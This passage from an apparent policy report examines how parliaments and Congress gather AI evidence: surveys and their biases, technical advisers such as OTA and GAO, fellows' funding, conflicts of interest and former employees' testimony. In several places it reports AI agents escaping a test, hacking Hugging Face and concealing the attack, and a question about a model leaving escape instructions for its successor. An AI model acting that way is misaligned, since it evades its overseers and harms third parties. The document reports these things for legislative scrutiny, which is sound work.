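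The wording is also easy to misread. The £400 billion is the extra output in the tenth year alone, but a reader could take it for the total benefit over the decade, because ten years at £38 billion comes to £380 billion. The total over all ten years is about £2.2 trillion at the top of the range and £650 billion at the bottom, so a reader who makes this mistake will underestimate what the OECD's higher figure implies.

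A bigger problem is that the committee's calculation treats productivity as output, when it is output per hour. The two grow at the same rate only if total hours worked stay the same. If AI displaced enough workers to cut total hours by 5% over the decade, the top figure would fall from £403 billion to about £237 billion. At the bottom of the range, the economy would end up about £33 billion smaller than without AI, even though each remaining hour of work would produce more. This assumption matters to a committee that is also studying AI and jobs.

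The upper figure could also be too low. The OECD published its estimate in October 2025, before developers released the models of 2026, and the calculation leaves out any growth the economy would have had without AI. If that growth were 1.5% a year, an extra 1.3 percentage points would be worth about £460 billion in year ten, because AI's contribution would apply to a larger economy.

### Who fills in the form

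Firms may also misreport their AI use. Allen suggests that when generative AI first became popular, staff may have been reluctant to admit using it because their employers worried about security. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to report using it as a sign of efficiency. Economists call this social desirability bias. If Allen is right, the bias has reversed within about three years, and some of the apparent growth in AI use may reflect a greater willingness to report it.

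The results of an industry survey can depend heavily on who replies. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's latest survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), asked people who use AI at work how it affected them. Among middle managers and junior staff, 47% reported at least one strain, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. But this senior group made up 1,078 of the 1,490 respondents (72%), far more than its share of any real workforce. A committee using the survey to learn how AI affects workers would therefore be relying mainly on answers from executives and senior managers.

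McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the findings. Tinkoff and Van der Veken lead its AI consulting business, and their report describes a small group of "high performers" who get the most from AI. High performers are more likely than others to say that they redesign their workflows and that their leaders are committed to AI, and a consultancy can help with both. The group consists of 92 respondents who said that AI accounted for at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and had brought it significant value. The same person therefore reported both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Someone enthusiastic about AI will tend to rate both highly, whether or not one led to the other.

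McKinsey has published results that do not suit its commercial interest. In its survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Such findings are usually safer to rely on than those that help the sponsor's sales.

The most useful result for legislators is a check on the respondents' forecasts. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, 14% said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both times, so a change in the sample does not explain the gap. This year 39% expect cuts. If they overestimate by the same proportion, about 17% will report cuts next summer. The forecast may be more accurate this time because AI has improved quickly, but anyone who quotes the 39%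 to a committee on employment should also quote the 14%.

Firms can be much more accurate about near-term plans that they control. At the start of 2025, about 9% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate was about the same by the end of June. A year later, slightly more than 20% expected to be using it in the first half of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the actual rate between 17% and 20% from December to early May, a little lower than businesses had expected.

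### Asking companies whether they are safe

Survey respondents do limited harm when they exaggerate how much AI their firm uses. Exaggeration matters more in answers about whether the AI is safe, because on that question almost all of them know which answer looks good.

In the 2024 survey of financial firms, 84% of those using AI said that they had an accountable person for the framework governing it. But most firms named three or more people or groups as accountable, and executives, software developers and ordinary business users each appeared on more than half of the lists. This makes the 84% figure less reassuring, because when something goes wrong, each accountable party may have expected another to act.

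In the survey, 34% of firms claimed "complete understanding" of the AI they used. That may be true of a simple fraud model built in-house, but no bank could truthfully claim it of a frontier model, which even its developers don't fully understand. The survey could not distinguish firms with simple models from firms that overestimated their expertise.

By 2026 there was a clearer reason for doubt. 凤凰网's figures show that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. A bank that tells a regulator its AI is safe may therefore only be repeating a supplier's claim about its own product. If a hundred banks gave the same answer because they had all asked the same supplier, a committee would be wrong to treat their answers as a hundred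 separate pieces of evidence.

Questionnaires to developers at least collect information directly from the companies. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the UK government asked leading developers for their safety policies, and academics scored the replies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, partly using a survey it sends them. These exercises let an MP compare companies without reading hundreds of pages, and they show which companies have not even promised to take a given measure. Missing promises are more informative than published ones because a promise is so easy to publish.

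However, a score measures only what the grader could see. A company that writes a careful policy and ignores it can outscore one that runs good tests but describes them badly. Publishing the criteria helps, but it also lets companies add the wording graders look for before the next round.

Unanswered questions are especially hard to score. Suppose a developer answers six questions out of ten and earns full marks on all six. It gets 100% if the grader leaves out the blanks and 60% if each counts as zero. Leaving out the blanks rewards companies for skipping embarrassing questions, but counting them as zero penalizes a company that has good safeguards and declines to answer on legal advice. Neither method is obviously right, so a committee that quotes a grade should find out which companies answered and how the grader treated those that didn't.

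The sponsor's interest also matters. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter that Bengio and Russell signed, which gives it a reason to grade strictly, just as a developer has a reason to describe itself generously. The remedy in both cases is to look at the evidence behind the grade or the description.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of experts have the same problems as questioning companies, and in some ways the problems are worse. A committee can cite what AI researchers as a group think about catastrophic risk instead of asking developers whether their models are dangerous, which seems to avoid the influence of the companies' interests.

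Suppose a pollster writes to 6,000 researchers, 1,000 reply, and 400 of those put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The headline will be that 40% of AI researchers see a serious risk. Among all 6,000, the true share could be as low as 7%, if none of the non-respondents agreed, or as high as 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are very unlikely. But people who think about AI risk a lot might be keener to answer, or people who find the subject silly might delete the email, and it is hard to say how strong either effect would be.

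The choice of average can matter as much as the sample. If five researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 19%. Campaigners can accurately quote whichever figure suits them. A committee would learn more from the full list, which shows that one respondent rates the risk far higher than the other four.

The wording of a question changes what people are estimating. "Human extinction" is narrower than an outcome as bad as extinction, which might include a permanent dictatorship. People tend to give higher numbers for this century than for the next ten years. If a question assumes that human-level AI has already arrived, the estimates no longer reflect doubts about whether it will. At his eighth forum, Chuck Schumer allowed each guest thirty seconds to give a "p(doom)", which left little time for such distinctions.

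Being an expert at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. McKinsey's respondents were predicting the size of their own organisations a year ahead, and more than twice as many expected cuts as later reported them. Researchers asked about human extinction are predicting something that has never happened and may be decades away, so nobody can improve their methods by checking past forecasts against outcomes.

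A well-run survey of a broad sample of researchers can show how common worry about AI catastrophe is among them, though not how likely the catastrophe is. The results can show that a witness is wrong to claim that only a few cranks worry about it, or that every serious scientist does.

### Writing a better questionnaire

The British government has taken care in measuring how businesses use AI. For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned a representative sample of UK businesses between January and April and completed 3,503 interviews. The researchers had first tested how people understood the questions and then run a pilot, and after the survey they interviewed fifty of the businesses in depth. The report has an annex on call outcomes, response rate and weighting, so readers can see how many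 businesses did not take part. A committee that wants to know how British businesses use AI should start with this report rather than with a consultancy's global survey.

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so a sample of that kind isn't possible, but a committee can write to all of them. It can also drop the anonymity that the Bank and the FCA gave their 118 firms. People answer more frankly when they are anonymous, but MPs can do little with a finding that three out of five developers test for biological risks if they don't know which three.

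Questions need to be worded so that they are hard to answer vaguely. Almost every company will answer yes to "Do you test your models for dangerous abilities before release?", even if it spent only an afternoon on testing. A better question would define its terms and ask for a list: every model the company has released or put to use internally since a given date, the tests it ran on each one, who ran them, when they finished, and when staff first used the model. It would also ask for the test reports. The dates would show whether any test finished after release, even if the company didn't say so.

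The committee should publish the replies side by side, leaving a blank under a company's name wherever it declined to answer. This puts some pressure on companies that Parliament cannot compel to respond. It also keeps readers from mistaking the companies that replied for the whole industry.

Committee staff could check a few answers at random, which would take far less work than checking them all. Suppose a developer answers forty factual questions and eight of the answers are false. If staff pick five at random and ask for the underlying records, they have about a 69% chance of picking at least one false answer. If they pick ten, the chance is about 92%. The committee would need someone able to read the records, perhaps with help from AISI, and it should tell the companies about the checks before they reply.

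## Technical advisers and in-house research bodies

A committee that asks a developer for its test records needs someone who can interpret them. Parliament and Congress both have such people. Some are permanent staff, while others are on loan from universities or paid for by charities. They do most of their work between hearings, out of public view.

### From the call for evidence to the report

Suppose a Commons committee decides to investigate whether frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon. A committee specialist, a member of its staff with a background in the subject, helps draft the terms of reference. Two of Parliament's research services can provide background reading. The Commons Library writes briefings for all MPs and answers their individual questions in confidence. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which dates from 1989 and serves both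 Houses, takes longer over its briefings, interviewing researchers, companies and officials and asking outside experts to review the draft.

Once submissions arrive, a specialist adviser, usually an academic who works for the committee part-time, can help assess them. The adviser might point out that a company's reassuring test used multiple-choice questions, which are weak evidence of whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and suggest a virologist who would know. Staff turn such points into a brief with questions for MPs to ask. Only members can question witnesses at the session, so an evasive answer goes unchallenged unless an MP notices it or somebody passes a note. Afterwards the adviser can check the draft report for mistakes, but the members decide what goes in it.

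In the US Congress, the two parties on a committee hire separate staffs, who write the briefing papers and the questions for witnesses. They can ask the Congressional Research Service for a quick explanation or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a longer study. Many offices also take on fellows, who are often scientists spending a year in Congress while paid by outside organizations.

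Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was the specialist adviser to the Lords inquiry into large language models. The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, thanked him when the Lords debated its report, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz had told the inquiry that the black box problem was solved. A professor of AI would have recognised that claim as false, but an adviser's job is to keep errors out of the committee's report, and the committee still published the firm's evidence uncorrected.

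Members also forget technical advice. Lynne Featherstone, who had heard the evidence, called the inquiry "very eye-opening" and gave a forceful account of the copyright dispute. But when describing how models produce their output, she couldn't remember whether the term was "black box" or "sandbox", which is a sealed environment for testing software. The slip did no harm because her argument was about paying artists, but it would matter more in a debate about AI agents escaping from a sandbox. An adviser to one committee also does little for the hundreds of other members who vote on a bill. Another peer, Jim Knight, told the House that it had "a big problem of conscious incompetence" and that the vast majority of members left technology to "a small group of usual suspects".

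### The Commons Library on AI safety

Library briefings reach more of those members. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) introduced MPs to the subject in October. Many busy MPs will probably read only its online summary, which is about two pages long.

The summary covers recent events well. It describes the Hugging Face attack, including the steps OpenAI's agents took to conceal it, and the incident response service that the government then announced. It also states plainly that Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful models and has not legislated for it.

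It is weaker on what those events imply. The summary mentions losing control of AI only under risks, in connection with superintelligence, which it calls hypothetical. The Hugging Face attack appears later, under governance. An MP could finish the page believing that loss of control is a question for the distant future, even though agents that nobody would call superintelligent had just got past a leading developer's controls.

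The Library's summary also contains no measurements, such as the task lengths that Samuel Hammond quoted to a House committee, so a reader can't tell whether an AI agent can do ten minutes' work or ten hours'. The summary explains what AISI does by linking to the announcement of the institute's 2023 launch, which describes what ministers wanted the testers to do but not what they have found.

Some of this comes from having to serve every party. A neutral briefing on superintelligence naturally reports that experts disagree, which they do. The content of a briefing also depends on the question asked. A House of Lords Library briefing deals directly with autonomous AI and loss of control because a peer had asked about a warning from the head of MI5 that such systems "may evade human oversight and control". A committee that wants more than an introduction should ask its researchers an equally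 narrow question, such as what the July attack showed about the controls that developers rely on.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once funded a much larger source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. The complaint that led to it would fit an AI hearing today. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees judged scientific programmes on testimony from "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money. He was more worried about the president's experts than about companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts this history. The service has a small stake in the subject, since Congress later named it as one of the agencies that could take over the office's work, but its account presents the views of both admirers and critics at length.

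An act of October 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a board of six senators and six representatives, with the director as a non-voting member. Each party held half the voting seats, so neither could win a vote alone. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. The act barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on other people's measurements. Congress later cut the office's funding but did not repeal the act, which is still in force. Anyone who revived the office under the act to examine frontier AI would have to settle whether testing a model on rented computers counts as running a laboratory or test facility.

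The office's annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its staff at 143 for its last decade, and the office relied heavily on contractors for the latest knowledge in each field. In just over twenty years it produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

An assessment usually began when a committee chair asked for one. A chair could also pass on a request from the senior minority member. Staff worked out the scope with contractors and an outside panel, gathered expert opinion, and sent a draft to reviewers. The finished report set out options and their consequences without recommending any, because members wanted to decide for themselves.

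Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said that a report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. Such delays would be a serious problem for frontier AI, because even at the slower of the doubling rates Hammond quoted, the length of task an AI system can manage would grow about sixfold in 18 months.

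### A paper on missile defence

The office's most disputed study concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The office assigned it to Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. He examined whether each proposed weapon, including lasers and particle beams, could destroy a missile in flight and how an enemy could defeat it. In 1984 he concluded that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to base policy on.

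Experts from the missile programme and from Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the paper's technical accuracy. The office's director, Jack Gibbons, chose three analysts to review it, and they commended it and told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied in a paper of its own that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence, and accused some of the office's staff of setting out to discredit the plan. In the same paper, Heritage praised the office's quality controls, which it said seemed no less careful than those of its sister agencies.

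The review therefore did not settle the dispute. Nearly everyone qualified to judge a study of a contested technology has already taken a position on it. If Congress commissioned a paper on whether developers could lose control of their models, the obvious reviewers would be people who work for those developers, used to work for them, or have signed letters asking them to stop development.

Nobody has built the shield that Reagan described, so Carter has been right so far. That did not protect the office from criticism, and Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking its work on missile defence as "pernicious and distorted" in 1988. Democrats had controlled the House throughout the office's existence, and many Republicans thought the office leaned Democratic despite its balanced board.

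When Republicans took over Congress in 1995 and cut the legislature's own spending, the Office of Technology Assessment was an easy target. Ron Packard, who ran the House subcommittee responsible, said that the GAO and the Congressional Research Service did much the same work, but admitted that the office employed "good, solid professionals". A plan to move a smaller version of the office into the research service failed, partly because Senate appropriators thought the merger would harm the service. The office's remaining funding ran out in February 1996.

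In 2019 the House approved $6 million to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, less than a fifth of its 1995 budget after adjusting for inflation, but the final law left out the money.

### What Congress uses now

Packard's argument took a long time to be borne out. The GAO, which is mainly an auditor, published its first technology assessment in November 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. Congress had set aside up to $500,000 for the trial, three senators asked for the topic, and the agency consulted 35 outside experts. By April 2020 the GAO had published only 16 assessments, fewer than one a year.

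GAO's technical work sped up after 2019, when the agency created a dedicated science team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. According to *Science and Technology* (2025), the team has published 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. The consultations are probably the most useful of these for a committee with a hearing next week.

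The wider agency is shrinking, though. The GAO budget request for 2027 would pay for 3,210 staff, about 365 (10.2%) fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. Its independence is in question too. FedScoop reports that the nominee to lead it for the next 15 years is a White House budget official. He says he would be impartial, but Senate Democrats object to how he was chosen and to his ties to his current boss.

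The Congressional Research Service works quickly and closely with members of Congress. It answers individual requests, usually in private, and avoids recommending how to vote. Staff can ask it basic questions, such as what a model's "weights" are, without embarrassment. But it isn't set up to spend a year with an outside panel evaluating a developer's safety tests.

In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the problem, recommended strengthening both agencies and adding a small science adviser's office to help committees hire their own experts. Its most worrying finding was that the number of committee staff, who would have to use this advice, fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Producing more technology assessments does little good if committees don't have time to read them.

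### Fellows and their funders

Offices like fellows because they fill some of that gap for free, but their outside funding caused a row. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit.

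Critics pointed out that the foundation was known for its concern about AI catastrophe and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They feared that fellows would steer Congress towards speculative dangers and towards licensing rules that the largest developers could easily afford. Horizon replied that funders did not choose the fellows or direct their work. People who worry about catastrophic risk could add that Congress badly needed technical help and was not paying for it, and that lobbyists were willing to supply their own. Politico soon reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies had also helped fund AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

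In both programmes, a question about biological testing can be good regardless of who pays the fellow who wrote it, so any bias is more likely to show in the questions that nobody drafts. A fellow hired to think about catastrophe might not draft a question about jobs, and a fellow whose programme depends on developers might not draft one about liability. Members have some protection against these omissions if their advisers come from several sources, but very little if they have only one fellow. Politico's reporting established who paid whom, but it did not show that any fellow had changed a bill to suit a funder, which would be hard to detect from outside.

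House witnesses have to disclose some of their funding on a public form, but someone watching a hearing has no easy way to learn who paid the person who wrote the questions. Committees could have each hearing's printed record name the funder of every fellow who worked on it, at almost no cost. Paying the fellows with public money would be even better.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Britain had its own dispute in September 2026, over Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, while working for Anthropic. Two days after his new job was announced, Chi Onwurah objected to the conflict of interest in the House of Commons science committee's letter of 4 September. She also asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by having someone step out of certain decisions.

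Clifford resigned as chair two days later, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Onwurah called his decision the right one but warned that "important questions remain", according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked ministers to publish their assessment of the conflict. He also complained that the business department, which the committee oversees, had not told it about the resignation.

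A different minister, McDonald (2026), who is responsible for science, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. McDonald wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for public boards, and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and ensure that ARIA's information was not used to help the company. During a handover lasting until 6 November, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

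There is a decent case for the original arrangement. Few people understand both frontier AI and government, and a rule against any overlap would drive some of them out of public work. Officials examined the problem before Matt Clifford started. Anthropic said he had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Clifford said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously, as quoted in The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

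Onwurah's case is stronger. Stepping out of a meeting works when a conflict concerns one contract or one grant. But the chair of a research funder also learns which ideas look promising, which teams are struggling and what ministers may pay for next, and he still knows all this when he goes to his other job. The Next Web reports that ARIA was also a paying customer of Anthropic. McDonald's letter doesn't mention this or say whether any conflict would be too serious for such safeguards. Officials had known about this conflict for more than a month before the public did.

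The lesson from Clifford's case also applies to committee advisers, although he was never one. An adviser normally declares the interests they hold on the day they are appointed, but an inquiry can last a year. Committees could ask advisers to say at once if they begin talking to an AI company about a job, and to stop seeing unpublished evidence until the members decide what to do.

### A Senate committee and a House caucus

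Several senators now want a committee that would keep AI expertise in one place. Keith (2026) reported in September that Senator Ben Ray Luján wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate policy (*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate leaders of both parties to set one up when the next Congress begins (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). He wrote to them after a researcher left Anthropic and warned of an industry-wide rush to build AI that improves itself.

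The idea then became part of the contest for Senate majority leader. After the Democrats won the Senate in November, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, proposing a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology. Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers, along with stronger oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

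Either version of the committee could hire staff who worked only on AI and remembered what companies had said months earlier. Those staff could help define "Recursive Self-Improvement", which Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider banning. The definition would have to distinguish a model redesigning its successor from an engineer using a chatbot to fix a bug. Hickenlooper's letter doesn't specify how many technical staff the committee would have. It also says the committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". The OTA lost Republican support even though its board was split evenly between the parties, so a committee with that purpose might lose it immediately.

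On 19 November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers quickly after a serious incident. George Whitesides, one of its chairs, said most other House groups concentrate on educating members or on legislation within their own parties (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

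Faster briefings would be useful, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI about safety in October, some three months after the Hugging Face attack. But a caucus is a voluntary group of members and can't compel anyone to attend or hand over records. The developer often holds most of the logs in the first days after an incident, so a quick briefing would rely largely on its account. The independent experts could at least tell members which logs to ask for.

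### Does in-house expertise change anything?

There is little evidence on how in-house experts affect committees' work. The best is Ban and colleagues' finding that the House committees that had relied most on the Office of Technology Assessment called relatively fewer researchers after it closed. This suggests that in-house experts affect whom a committee hears from, but it doesn't show that the committees then asked worse questions or wrote worse laws.

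Most other evidence comes from the office's admirers, who say that its reports shaped laws on energy, health care and national security, and its critics, who say that the reports went unused. Both can cite examples. The GAO counts its assessments and consultations, which measures how much advice it gave. On missile defence, Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for but kept funding the programme for years, and Carter's paper was only one of many influences on those votes.

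Better evidence would be cheap to collect. GAO staff already comment on draft legislation, so the agency could keep the version it received and the version Congress voted on, and record which technical errors disappeared. Fellowship programmes could learn even more by assigning some fellows at random. When two offices want the same fellow and the fellow would be happy in either, the programme could toss a coin. After a few years, researchers could compare the questions that members with and without a fellow put to AI developers, without knowing who had asked each one. They could count how often members followed up on vague answers and how often their premises were correct. With only a few dozen placements a year, the study would miss small effects, but it could detect one large enough to justify a new office.

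## Former employees, sworn testimony and compelled documents

Some former employees know what a company's logs contain because they worked with them. On 17 September 2024, the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Sam Altman the year before heard from four people who had left AI companies. They testified under oath, as Altman had. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that executives with a financial interest in AI had made it a lot of promises, and that "today we start to test those promises".

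### Four insiders before the Senate

Two of the four had been at OpenAI. Helen Toner sat on its board from 2021 until November 2023, when she voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. William Saunders worked there for three years as a safety researcher and resigned in February 2024. David Evan Harris had worked at Meta, and Margaret Mitchell at Google and Microsoft.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) contains the gravest factual allegation. Saunders wrote that, for long periods, he "or hundreds of other engineers" could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Few of the other allegations were as specific, and some rested on other people's work.

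| Allegation | Basis | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders's own experience | Access logs and records of repaired flaws |
| OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigorous testing | Saunders's own experience | Dates of each test and each release |
| Microsoft launched GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval | Toner, citing press reports | The board's minutes and the launch date |
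| Trust and safety teams have shrunk dramatically | Harris, citing an advocacy group's report | Staff numbers from each company |
| Human-level AI is plausible within three years | Saunders's judgement | Waiting until September 2027 |

The first four depend on records that the companies held and the senators did not.

Toner had been a director of OpenAI, but her examples were already public. In the transcript Hendrix published, Richard Blumenthal told her he was very respectful of the limits on what she could discuss and asked what had taught her that the company's internal guardrails were fragile. She replied that there had "now been enough public reporting" to illustrate it. She said Microsoft had given GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without waiting for the safety board it had set up with OpenAI. She probably knew more than she told the senators.

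Saunders overstated OpenAI's progress in the claim that was easiest to check. He told the senators that the company's new model, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. OpenAI had announced a few days earlier that a version tuned for programming ranked in the 49th percentile under the contest's rules. That version reached a gold-medal score only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. Saunders had no obvious motive to flatter his former employer, so this looks like an honest mistake, which testifying under oath does not prevent.

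Hawley then tried to get Toner, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, to contradict his 2023 testimony. He read her a passage which said that before any release OpenAI "conducts extensive testing", brings in outside experts and puts safety monitoring in place, and asked whether it was accurate. "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," she said. In her view, the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. A safety team might help design a product from the start, or it might receive the finished product a couple of weeks before launch with orders to make it as good as it could. Altman's statement would be true in either case.

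Harris had spent five years inside Meta but was an outsider at Google, and he was careful about what he did not know. When John Kennedy asked whether any company was properly telling people when they were looking at AI-generated material, Harris named Google DeepMind's watermarking tool and added, "Looks good. I haven't tested it."

### Former staff, then the companies

Two years later a Commons committee heard from insiders and companies on the same afternoon. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's witness list for 13 October, has three panels, starting at two, three and four o'clock. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, spoke first, along with Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI,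 Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta followed. The last panel had Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, with Cat Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones of the business department.

Kokotajlo told MPs that he resigned because he had come to believe OpenAI would not behave responsibly in building superintelligence (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He thought companies across the industry were developing ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them. He had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and he alleged that OpenAI had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts.

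Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling the technology "dangerous", and said that the label did not affect whether it was dangerous. He had left in late 2024, and he acknowledged that the culture might have changed since then.

Much of this concerned attitudes, which are hard to verify. An executive can always reply that nobody meant to pressure anyone. A forecast that the company refused to publish is easier to verify because it is a document with a date and an author, and MPs could ask for it.

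Some of the evidence was second-hand. Koopman mentions that a former OpenAI researcher passed on an Anthropic employee's view that there was a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. MPs could do little with the estimate without the employee's reasoning, but Anthropic's representative appeared next and they could ask him about it.

Four witnesses shared each of the first two hours, so each had about fifteen minutes, including questions. If all eleven committee members had attended and split the time equally, each would have had about five and a half minutes with a panel, hardly more than an American committee member gets.

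All four companies sent people who work on policy. That was reasonable, because a head of policy can answer the sample questions that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published three weeks earlier. These included whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, such as deceptive behaviour and unauthorised copying, and what would stop a race to the bottom on safety. But three months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, MPs might also have wanted to know when staff first noticed that the agents had left the test, and who decided what to do next. For those answers they needed somebody who had worked on the incident.

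The companies disagreed about what the law should require. Liam Byrne, the chair, described their position the next day as "disarray", and said that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when it would act. Byrne was launching an inquiry into new rules when he wrote this, so he had some reason to exaggerate the confusion. The officials' admission is still useful, since civil servants seldom volunteer that ministers have no plan. The companies' disagreement is also a small point in favour of putting rivals on one panel, although MPs needed help with the facts as well as the rules.

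The companies spoke after their former staff and could answer them, but the former staff had no chance to reply. The committee could have fixed this by recalling two of them for ten minutes after the companies spoke. If OpenAI's representative said that the culture Adler remembered was gone, Adler could have suggested how MPs might check.

Even so, the first panel seems to have influenced the committee. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks. It supports this with four references, all to questions numbered between 6 and 23, which are early enough that they could have been put to the former insiders in the first hour.

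### Twenty-three questions without a subpoena

House Democrats wanted something tougher than the British session. On 10 August 2026 they sent OpenAI 23 questions about the summer's security incidents and asked for answers by 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led the 29 members who signed. They also asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, in writing for public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

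One of the 23 questions was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Asking this is much better than asking a chief executive for his worst nightmare, because the company should be able to tell from its records whether it happened. If the company didn't know, that would be alarming too.

But the Democrats were in the minority and could not compel anyone to reply, so the letters depended on the goodwill of OpenAI and Speaker Johnson. Johnson had met Altman in June, when Altman was urging Congress to fund model testing but not to require approval for models. Stanciuc writes that Johnson called the meeting very good and productive, and afterwards spoke of a light-touch framework.

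Chi Onwurah's letter of 4 September to the minister for AI also gave a fortnight's notice. The minister is answerable to Parliament in a way that OpenAI is not, but he could tell her only what the company had told the government about the hack or what officials had found out themselves.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Casar's colleagues could then subpoena answers to the August questions. By then the incidents will be about half a year old, and some of the engineers who dealt with them may have left.

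### Jensen Huang in December

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered Congress's questions once the majority party wanted to question him. In June he declined to testify at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, according to Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat. By December Republicans, who held the majority, wanted to question him too. He spent more than eleven hours answering House members in private on 1 December, and two days later he testified under oath to the Senate committee (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

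Nvidia's chips are central to frontier AI, and the US government restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the senators' main subjects as chips smuggled into China, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. According to Mollman and Feldman, US intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of connections to Chinese intelligence.

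Jensen Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but that this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and had developed technology to help locate its chips. He also said he had not known that Alice Huang might be an intelligence asset or that chips were reaching China through Megaspeed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

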